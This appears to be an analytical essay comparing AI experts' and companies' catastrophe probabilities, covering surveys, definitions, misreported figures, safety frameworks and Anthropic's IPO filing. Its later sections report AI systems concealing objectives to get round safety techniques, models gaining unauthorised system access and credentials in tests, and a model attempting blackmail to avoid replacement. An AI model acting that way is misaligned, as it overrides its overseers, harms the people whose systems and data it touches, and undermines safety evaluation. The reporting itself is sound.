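Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published the videos online in autumn 2026. The series followed Coxon's resignation, and Palisade says it broadly agrees with him.

Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the chance of human extinction at one half if someone builds superintelligence, comparing it to a coin toss. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reported the figure without that condition, which makes it sound like an unconditional forecast. His unconditional probability is presumably lower, unless he thinks superintelligence is certain to arrive.

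Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. Mary Phuong, also at DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

SMARTmania reported that Irving thinks the companies could stop on their own, and that they exaggerate the coordination problem when they explain that they can't slow down because nobody can stop unless everybody does. In an account of another interview, Tom Reed quotes him as saying that fewer than ten people would have to agree to a slowdown, including the heads of the laboratories and the leaders of a couple of countries.

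Palisade doesn't claim that its interviewees are typical. It approached people through its own contacts, and most of those who accepted had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and at first released 12, so its choice of which to publish first also affected what viewers heard. The only interviewee from Anthropic in those 12 was Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade. He said he had left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight.

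The series therefore helps explain why particular well-informed people are worried, but it can't show how many of their colleagues are. Twelve people chosen this way could all give 50% even if the typical employee at their company would say 2%.

### Why the figures are higher

Former employees may give higher figures because they are free to say what they think after leaving, which would mean that the companies contain many more pessimists than the public hears from. Alternatively, the most worried employees may be the ones who leave and get interviewed, in which case the public would be hearing from nearly all the pessimists.

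There is direct evidence that companies have discouraged people from speaking. OpenAI threatened former staff with heavy losses in its exit agreements, and the four people who signed the 2024 letter while still working there did so anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He usually puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50% before he allowed for other people's opinions.

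Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could keep their shares by signing an exit agreement that barred them from criticising the company. The agreements silenced some people. Those who spoke anyway risked losing valuable shares, which people who thought the danger was small had little reason to do, so they were less typical of former staff.

The individual cases mostly fit the second explanation, because these people didn't need to resign before they could say the risk was serious. Leike gave his range while he was still at OpenAI. Kokotajlo was writing about AI takeover before he joined the company. Nanda and Hubinger have stated high figures without leaving, and current staff have publicly called for a slower pace, for instance in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

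Former staff can give much higher estimates than current staff because more worried employees are more likely to leave, even if nobody changes or hides their views. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 put the risk at 50% and 900 put it at 5%, for an average of 9.5%. In a given year, a fifth of the more worried group leaves, compared with a twentieth of the others.

| Group | Worried (50%) | Not worried (5%) | Average estimate |
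|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 900 | 9.5% |
| People who leave | 20 | 45 | About 19% |
| Leavers who give interviews | 10 | 3 | About 40% |

In the last row, half of the former staff who are worried talk to journalists, compared with one in 15 of the rest. The average estimate quadruples, even though everyone states theirs honestly. People who leave to start a company or spend time with their children are rarely asked for their p(doom).

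Lists of worried insiders leave out LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and still thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A wider sample of former staff might include views like his.

Safety researchers' estimates are harder to weigh. Many of them chose the work because they were worried, but they also know more than most people about how models misbehave. Discounting their estimates entirely would discard their expertise along with their bias. Coxon is useful evidence because he worked on making models more capable, but he is one researcher, and he was worried enough to resign.

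Selection may also make the average estimate among current staff too low. An employee who thinks the work has a 50% chance of killing everyone has a strong reason to leave, and those who stay are strongly motivated to believe that the danger is smaller or that their presence helps.

Selection probably explains most of the gap between these figures and those of a typical AI researcher. It explains less of the gap between former staff and chief executives, who rarely give numbers and have the most to lose from giving a high one. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public concerns the second gap, but no survey has tested it.

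### The wider field

In December 2024, AI Impacts again asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. It published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 responses had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, SMARTmania reported.

Nanda's "at least 10%" is therefore an ordinary opinion in the field, even though it alarmed many people who heard it. The estimates of Kokotajlo and Duvenaud are much less common. The mean answer was 18%, so at most 36% of respondents can have answered 50% or higher, because a larger share would have raised the mean above 18% even if everyone else had answered zero. By the same reasoning, at most about a quarter can have answered 70% or higher. The real shares are probably well below these limits.

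AI Impacts worded the question in several ways in its 2023 survey. One version had a median of 5%, and another, about people's inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%, so the difference between those figures doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried. In a 2022 survey, 48% of 738 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

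The survey also has a selection problem, since only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Those who worry about extinction may have been more likely to reply, although the questionnaire covered many other subjects too. The researchers gave their 10% estimate nearly two years before Christiano gave his. They answered before the incidents and rapid progress of 2026, which persuaded him that the danger was close.

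## Whether the stated figures describe the same event

Most of the estimates quoted so far are answers to different questions. When several of them were in the news together in September 2026, *We’re all going to die?*, in a political scientist's newsletter, Hegemon, called it "a bidding war over the doomsday odds", but the comparison is inexact because the estimates are not all for the same event.

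Coxon's row in the table is based on a paraphrase in TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), and LeCun's number comes from a popular online list. Altman, Hassabis and Pichai are not in the table because they have declined to give a number.

| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction | One year after roughly human-level AI | Human-level AI arrives |
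| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Emmett Shear | June 2023 | 5% to 50% | Not stated ("doom") | Not stated | Not stated |
| Jan Leike | 2023 | 10% to 90% | Not stated ("doom") | Not stated | Not stated |
| Victoria Krakovna | 2023 | About 20% | AI catastrophe | By 2100 | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Not stated | Not stated |
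| Elon Musk | March 2024 | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes people out | Not stated | Not stated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 70% | Destruction of humanity, or catastrophic harm to it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | March 2025 | 20%, "maybe 10 percent" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years | Not stated |
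| David Duvenaud | 2025 | 85% | Not stated ("doom") | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | Extinction | Ten years | Not stated |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | 10% | Extinction | Ten years | AI companies don't get the danger in check |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | Not stated |
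| Alex Turner | October 2026 | About 33% | AI catastrophe | Ten years | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | Autumn 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated | Someone builds superintelligence |
| Neel Nanda | Autumn 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | Not stated |

Ten of the 19 rows have no time limit, and only four have a condition. No two people specified the same outcome, time limit and condition. Nanda's row matches LeCun's only because neither of them gave a time limit or a condition.

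### How far definitions can explain the gaps

One person with settled views can honestly give very different probabilities. A researcher might think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe. She might also think that half of those catastrophes would kill everyone, and that a quarter of the danger falls within the next ten years.

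| What an interviewer asks her | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence? | 40% |
| How likely is a catastrophe this century? | 20% |
| How likely is extinction this century? | 10% |
| How likely is extinction in the next ten years? | 2.5% |

Her highest answer is 16 times her lowest, and more than half of the rows in the first table fall between the two. So different definitions could account for much of the apparent disagreement. Checking this means converting the real figures to a common basis, which usually requires information the speaker didn't give.

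### Converting a deadline

Hubinger gave extinction more than a 10% chance within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, call it r, then humanity survives the decade with probability (1 − r)¹⁰. Setting that to 90% gives

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

Christiano's 15% over three years is about 5.3% a year by the same method, five times Hubinger's figure. But Christiano was talking about loss of control, which might leave most people alive. In 2023 he thought that about half of the takeover risk involved most people dying. If he still thinks so, his 15% implies a 7.5% chance of mass death, or about 2.6% a year. Hubinger said "more than", which could easily account for the remaining gap, so the two may not disagree.

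The constant rate is only a simplification. Hubinger said the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, so he presumably thinks the yearly risk starts well below its average and rises.

### Removing a condition

Irving's 50% applies only if someone builds superintelligence. If the chance of that is also 50%, and AI can't cause extinction without it, the overall probability is

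0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the chance of superintelligence is 20%, the overall figure falls to 10%, and if it is 90%, the figure rises to 45%. Nanda's "at least 10%" is therefore compatible with Irving's 50%, although readers who saw only the two numbers could conclude that Irving is five times as worried. The two may agree about how dangerous superintelligence is but disagree about whether anyone will build it, or they may agree on both.

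In TMZ's paraphrase, Coxon gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years if AI companies don't get the danger in check. If he thinks they might, and that this would lower the risk, his overall probability must be below 10%. Hubinger put his own above 10% without any such condition. On these figures, Coxon, who resigned, is slightly more optimistic than his colleague Hubinger, who stayed, but the paraphrase is too loose to make this comparison very reliable.

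### Amodei's fork in numbers

Amodei told CNN that the risk is "very low" on the right path, and told CBS News that it is "very high" if people build AI in the wrong way. He gave no numbers for either case, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

Say the risk is 2% on the good path and 30% on the bad one, and let q be the chance that people take the bad path. Then

overall risk = q × 30% + (1 − q) × 2%, so q = (overall risk − 2%) / 28%

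In 2023, Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% for the overall risk. With these path risks, 10% implies that q is about 29%, and 25% implies that it is about 82%. Someone at the low end of the range therefore expects people to choose well, while someone at the high end is fairly sure that they won't.

The same total can also come from different beliefs. If the bad path carries a 90% risk instead of 30%, an overall 25% implies only a 26% chance of taking it. One person at 25% might expect the industry to behave badly but probably avoid catastrophe, while another might expect it to behave well but think that bad behaviour would almost certainly be fatal.

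A listener who hears only the two path risks learns how much good choices reduce the risk, which is 28 percentage points in the first example. That is more useful to a voter or a minister than 10% alone, because it gives them a reason to act. It also makes the argument easier to examine, because a critic can accept the 30% and dispute the 2%, for instance by pointing out that nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence.

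But the listener no longer knows how worried to be. With path risks of 2% and 30%, the total could be anything between them. The missing number, q, is the speaker's forecast of how the industry will behave. The head of a leading AI company is unusually well informed about that, but q is also the figure most likely to embarrass him, since a high q would mean predicting that his rivals, or his own company, will act badly.

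Amodei also thinks going too slowly would make the risk very high, so his bad path includes going too slowly as well as too fast. A listener deciding whether to support a slowdown needs to know which he considers more likely.

### How figures change in retelling

Journalists mostly copy the percentage correctly but change what it refers to. The Blaze's article quotes Amodei's actual sentence, but its headline turned his 10% to 25% into "one in four" for destroying humanity. The Blaze had taken the wrong outcome from the Daily Mail. eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate* credited the range to an interview with Liron Shapira, but Amodei gave it on a different podcast from the one Shapira hosts, so anyone checking the wording would have looked in the wrong place.

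Within days, an article had changed the deadline in Hubinger's estimate. His post said "within the next decade", which ends in 2036. He was replying to Coxon, who had written "by the end of the decade", which means around 2030. The phrases look alike, and IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* prints both. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later describes his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us "by 2030".

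Treating Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years as a 10% risk by 2030 roughly triples the estimate for the shorter period. A constant risk of 1.05% a year adds up to 10% over ten years, but only about 3.4% from September 2026 to the start of 2030. Reaching 10% by then would require about 3.1% a year, or 27% over ten years. The exaggeration is even greater if Hubinger expects most of the danger late in the ten-year period.

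The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, published on 10 September, also attributed Hubinger's percentage to Coxon and gave the wrong deadline, although the article itself gets both right. Coxon's resignation thread contained no percentage, and he gave TMZ his own figure of 10% only the next day. The Canadian newspaper L'Express was therefore partly right when it later credited him with 10% within ten years, but it wrongly treated this as the statement that caused the stir in September and left out his condition.

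Maxwell made the opposite change. The summary of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reduces Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10% and adds "without proper safeguards". This turns an overall forecast into a milder claim, an estimate only for the case where proper safeguards are missing.

Lists of p(doom) figures may do more lasting damage because people copy them. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction but lists Amodei at 10% to 25%, though Amodei's estimate wasn't only about extinction. The same list repeats the doubtful 30% for Musk and puts Altman at ">0%", although he declined to give a number.

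Most of these errors make the claim more frightening, because the writer picks the top of a range, the worst outcome or the nearest date. A headline has room for an accurate version. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both include Hubinger's threshold, outcome and deadline.

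### Whether such numbers measure anything

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", which would leave little point in comparing one person's figure with another's. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make the case more carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no reliable theory to estimate it from, whereas astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike partly from physics. Forecasters have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe the public a justification for costly restrictions, and that these probabilities can't provide one.

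The best defence of the figures is that they measure the speaker's confidence. Hegemon accepts them on that basis, as long as nobody mistakes them for calculated odds, like those of a lottery. A hunch may be poor grounds for a law, but it shows whether the head of an AI company believes his product could end civilisation. Unless the speakers define their terms, however, a reader can't tell whether one hunch contradicts another, or contradicts what the same person said last year.

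Better definitions would also make some forecasts testable. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times, described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts for the smaller losses, and the results may help them judge the forecasts for the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. Hubinger's figure, spread evenly, implies about 3.4% for a far worse outcome.

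### Which disagreements survive

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of any civilisation-scale catastrophe at any time can both be right, because the second event includes the first.

Kokotajlo and Amodei almost certainly disagree, since they described similar outcomes, neither gave a deadline, and Kokotajlo's 70% is far above Amodei's 25%. The source of their disagreement is less clear. If the two paths had the illustrative risks of 2% and 30%, even someone certain that people would take the bad path would put the overall risk at only 30%, so Kokotajlo must think that path is much more dangerous. Amodei may think so too, since he calls its risk "very high". They could then agree about the risk of each path and differ only on how likely people are to take the bad one.

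LeCun and Hubinger disagree under any definition. Both figures concern extinction, and Hubinger's is at least a thousand times LeCun's. Giving LeCun's a ten-year deadline can't narrow the gap, because the risk over a shorter period can't be higher. His doubts about language models might explain part of the gap, if he thinks superintelligence is a long way off. But even if he gave it only a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, he would have to put the chance that it then kills everyone below 1% to stay under 0.01%. Irving puts that chance at about 50%. LeCun's number is too informal for the exact ratio to matter, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

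Surveys show the same thing on a larger scale, because everyone answers the same question. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, according to the chart Hanania reproduces in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave 111 AI experts the same definition of AGI and asked whether they agreed with nine statements about it. The answers fell into two groups. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. Others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, and 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation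 and control.

The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. They might worry more if they read it, or they may have skipped it because they find the premise silly. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of those were safety researchers, so the percentages are rough. Still, the two groups disagree about how machines will behave, as LeCun and Russell did in their debate about the coffee robot, where LeCun rejected an argument he knows well.

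Using the same definition can also reveal disagreements between leaders who state similar figures. Musk's 10% to 20% is close to Amodei's 10% to 25%, but Musk's figure makes sense only if it excludes futures in which kind machines take control permanently. Altman and Brockman want to rule out those futures. A question about control alone would show this difference.

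## What company documents say compared with executives' figures

No frontier developer appears to have published a catastrophe probability in its own name, though this is hard to prove. Reporters collect these numbers eagerly and would hardly have missed an official estimate of human extinction. Amodei, Musk, Hubinger and Christiano all gave personal figures. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's spokesperson said AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and pointed to the company's tests and safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

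While executives state probabilities of catastrophe, company documents describe scenarios, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and rate models in words. When companies sell shares, they also warn investors about catastrophe.

### Scenarios without weights

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* came out in March 2023, seven months before Amodei gave his range of 10% to 25%. It describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Its phrase "more likely than not" refers to rapid AI progress. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the scenarios could produce an overall figure.

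| Scenario | Anthropic's description | Chance of the scenario | Risk of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing safety methods are largely sufficient | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough work can prevent it | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| Pessimistic | Safety is essentially unsolvable | 10% | 90% | 9 points |

The total is 19.4%, which is within Amodei's range. Nearly half of it comes from the pessimistic scenario, which has only a one-in-ten chance. Anthropic wrote that nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI in that scenario, so the 90% chance of catastrophe applies only if people build it anyway.

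Anthropic gave no probabilities for its scenarios because it considered the safety of future systems very hard to predict. It preferred to run experiments that would show which scenario is real. But it conceded that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. In that case, good results with today's models would be weak evidence against the worst case.

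The odds mentioned in OpenAI's 2018 Charter are for the arrival of AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, for example one with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. In their 2023 post on superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" but gave no number. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety counts the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear case of severe harm and leaves society to decide which lesser harms are severe. It doesn't estimate the probability of any of these harms.

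### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties safeguards to measured dangerous capabilities. The company starts with a particular harm, such as an attack with an engineered virus, and works out how an AI model could help cause it. It then sets a threshold, the level of skill at which a model would make the attack considerably easier, and tests its models against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, and sometimes before the company trains it further.

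Capability thresholds let a developer set policy without estimating how likely an attack is. That estimate would require knowing how many people want to carry one out, how many would get past the safeguards, and how many of those would succeed. Testing what a model can do is much easier, so thresholds are a sensible basis for a policy.

Companies revise their frameworks often, so the dates in this table matter.

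| Company and document | What counts as severe or catastrophic | How the company expresses risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | "High" and "Critical" capability |
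| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Severe harm, with no number | Critical capability levels |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity, with no number | Moderate, high or critical risk |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Large-scale threats to public safety and national security, with no number | Low, medium, high or critical risk |
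| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Scores on tests of the model's behaviour |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions refer to harm to thousands of people, and extinction would kill roughly a million times as many. If a company published a probability of severe harm, that figure should therefore be higher than its staff's estimates of extinction for the same causes and period.

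The frameworks cover fewer causes, though. Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI escaping human control. An Anthropic policy proposal concentrates on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make these worse. In his essay, Amodei also worries about dictators using AI to seize power and about economic upheaval. The slow loss of human influence that Duvenaud fears is even harder to fit into a framework, because no single model causes it and no pre-release test would reveal it.

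xAI's framework has numerical limits that look a little like probabilities. In August 2025 the company's condition for deploying a model was that it should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when someone puts pressure on it. The limit applies to lies in a test, so it can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe. It is also a strangely loose one for a company whose founder calls honesty the key to safe AI.

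Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, which state law defines as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Company lawyers would probably rather defend describing a risk as "low" than putting it at 0.3%.

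### Very low in July, low in September

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model, covering the model's capabilities, tests and risks. The company rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which seems to contradict both ratings.

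The rating applies to one model with its safeguards in place, and only to harm from misaligned behaviour. Amodei's figure covers harm by any route from every developer's systems, including ones not yet built, and has no time limit.

Suppose that developers together release 20 frontier models a year for ten years, and that each one has the same independent risk r of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

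1 − (1 − r)²⁰⁰

| Risk from each model | Total over 200 models |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.14% | 25% |
| 1% | 87% |

A risk of 0.14% is about one in 700, which many people would call very low. Two hundred models, each with that risk, would still add up to Amodei's 25%. The risks won't be equal, since he worries mostly about systems far more capable than today's. Current models could therefore contribute almost nothing to his total, which makes the two claims even easier to reconcile. Hubinger and Coxon also think today's models pose little or no risk of extinction.

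A verbal rating can cover a wide range of probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by defining their terms. A failure that would destroy an airliner has to be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per hour of flight. By that standard, a one-in-700 chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is far too high.

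The change from "very low" to "low" in two months may matter more than either rating, because a series of mostly reassuring ratings can add up to a high total risk quite quickly. In an invented example, if the risk started at 0.1% and doubled with each release, the total over eight releases would be about 23%. At one release every two months, that would take little more than a year. One step on Anthropic's scale could be much smaller or larger than a doubling.

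### What the difference in scope can't explain

A rating depends on the tests behind it. Anthropic told investors in its draft share prospectus that models' possible awareness of being evaluated is a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company wrote in the final version that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

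Suppose a model passes its tests, and there is a 95% chance that the tests are right and the danger is negligible, and a 5% chance that they missed a flaw with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong. A company that expects to see less and less of what its models are doing should find it harder with each release to justify calling the risk "low", even if the test results stay good.

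Amodei's estimate of a 25% total risk would be inconsistent with expecting every future model, from every company, to deserve a rating of "very low" in the strict sense of one in 10,000, unless he expects thousands of models or thinks nearly all the danger comes from something other than misalignment. If misaligned AI accounts for much of his figure, someone, possibly Anthropic, will eventually build a system that deserves a rating far worse than "low".

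Readers of the system cards also need to know which rating would stop a release. Kaplan (2023) gave Anthropic's answer in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, telling the US Senate that the company's policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

In September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would handle the possible end of civilisation in a share prospectus, calling it "a doozy of a risk factor". Anthropic provided an answer on 26 October, when it published its prospectus, which American companies file on a form called the S-1. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risks.

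Most reports on Anthropic's SEC filing quoted the same phrase, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the whole sentence, which is much more cautious. It begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also attributes the concerns to regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concerns are about "sufficiently advanced" systems built and run without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

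In this sentence, Anthropic reports that people outside the company and some within it are worried. It doesn't say that the company shares the worry, or that the worried people include its chief executive and its head of alignment science. The sentence isn't specifically about Anthropic's products, although according to ABC's subheading, Anthropic said its products could pose the risk, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes it similarly. The sentence also doesn't contain the word "extinction", which is in Fortune's headline.

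Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk appears in the filing only briefly and "only in the passive voice". He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger quite a lot, and that it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

He is right about that sentence, but Anthropic was blunter elsewhere in the filing. It said its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had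 found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Reporters disagreed about one of these disclosures. Mills reports that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have already behaved in ways resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presents the passage as a warning only about future systems. Mills is probably right, because Anthropic published tests in 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

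The filing and Amodei's public remarks cover several of the same dangers in very different language.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks |
| Whose opinion it is | His own | People inside and outside the company |
| AI acting by itself | Within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
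| Pace of progress | "A warning sign that we need to slow down" | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |
| Danger from rivals | The risk would exist without Anthropic | An accident at any developer could bring public backlash and strict regulation |

The warning about the swarm comes from September, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* printed it alongside the prospectus. The two are fairly close in substance, especially about speed. The prospectus leaves out how likely Amodei thinks any of this is and how soon he expects it. If its 335 pages had contained an official probability of catastrophe, the reporters who searched them would surely have led with it.

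### Why a prospectus is a poor place to look for a p(doom)

American law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus and for leaving out important facts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that investors can also sue over an opinion in a prospectus if the company didn't sincerely hold it or hid important facts about its basis. "We believe the risk is 10%" would expose the company to a lawsuit from anyone who could show it had no good grounds for the number. "Concerns have been raised" is a true statement of fact, which probably explains the wording better than any wish to hide Amodei's opinion.

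The document is also meant only to help people decide whether to buy the shares. Human extinction hardly affects that decision, because it would wipe out every other investment too. Mowshowitz made a similar point as a joke, saying that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform the same if the company killed everyone.

Investors have more reason to care about a disaster that ruins Anthropic but that they would survive. Anthropic was frank about this risk, writing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. That statement gives a better idea of the scale Anthropic has in mind than the sentence about existential risk does, though neither gives a probability.

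The length of the risk section is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Mills counts 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in the risk section of Meta's 2012 prospectus. But she also counts 50,400 in the risk section of the prospectus for Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers that is not generally seen as a danger to humanity.

### What the other companies have filed

SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in the main part of its prospectus to risks, by Reuters' count. Those pages cover its rockets and satellites as well as AI. Musk has put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. Reuters reported that few public companies, if any, had ever suggested that their own technology might cause human extinction.

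OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted paperwork for a share sale, saying it expected the news to leak (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Altman said in September that the sale wouldn't happen that year. When OpenAI publishes a prospectus, its lawyers will have to decide how to address Altman's statement to Fortune that no laboratory has solved alignment.

Companies that are already public use milder language than Anthropic when they describe the risks of AI in their annual reports. Alphabet's report for 2024 warned that unintended consequences of its AI tools might affect human rights, privacy, employment and "other social concerns", and so lead to lawsuits or damage its brands. Pichai, who signed that report in February 2025, told Lex Fridman four months later that the underlying risk of catastrophe was "actually pretty high". Microsoft's reports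 mention flawed algorithms and biased data, and Meta's mention misinformation, discrimination and harmful content.

The gap between what executives say in interviews and what the company files is therefore wider at Alphabet than at Anthropic. Alphabet's annual report gives no sign that its chief executive, Pichai, takes the end of humanity seriously. Pichai could fairly answer that he expects humanity to deal with the danger, and that advertising matters far more to his shareholders than AGI does. Annual reports also mainly cover threats to the business in the next few years.

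### What Kaplan wrote to the Senate

Written testimony is for a different audience, one that may be deciding whether to regulate. On 6 December 2023, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, submitted a statement to a Senate forum whose title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Amodei had given his range of 10% to 25% two months earlier.

Kaplan didn't mention that range or give one of his own. He defined catastrophic risks as those where a model could directly cause "large-scale devastation", either because terrorists or states misuse it or because it acts against its designers' intentions. He left out the thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Anthropic's policy gave as examples. He wrote that the systems available at the time were not an imminent concern.

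Several passages of the Senate statement repeat Anthropic's essay *Core views* almost word for word. Both texts argue that it may be hard to control systems as intelligent as their designers. *Core views* also says that the consequences of failure "could be dire" and that the social disruption from rapid progress could itself be catastrophic. Neither phrase is in the Senate statement. The essay describes a pessimistic scenario in which safety is unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI, while the statement says only that it is crucial to prepare for "less optimistic scenarios".

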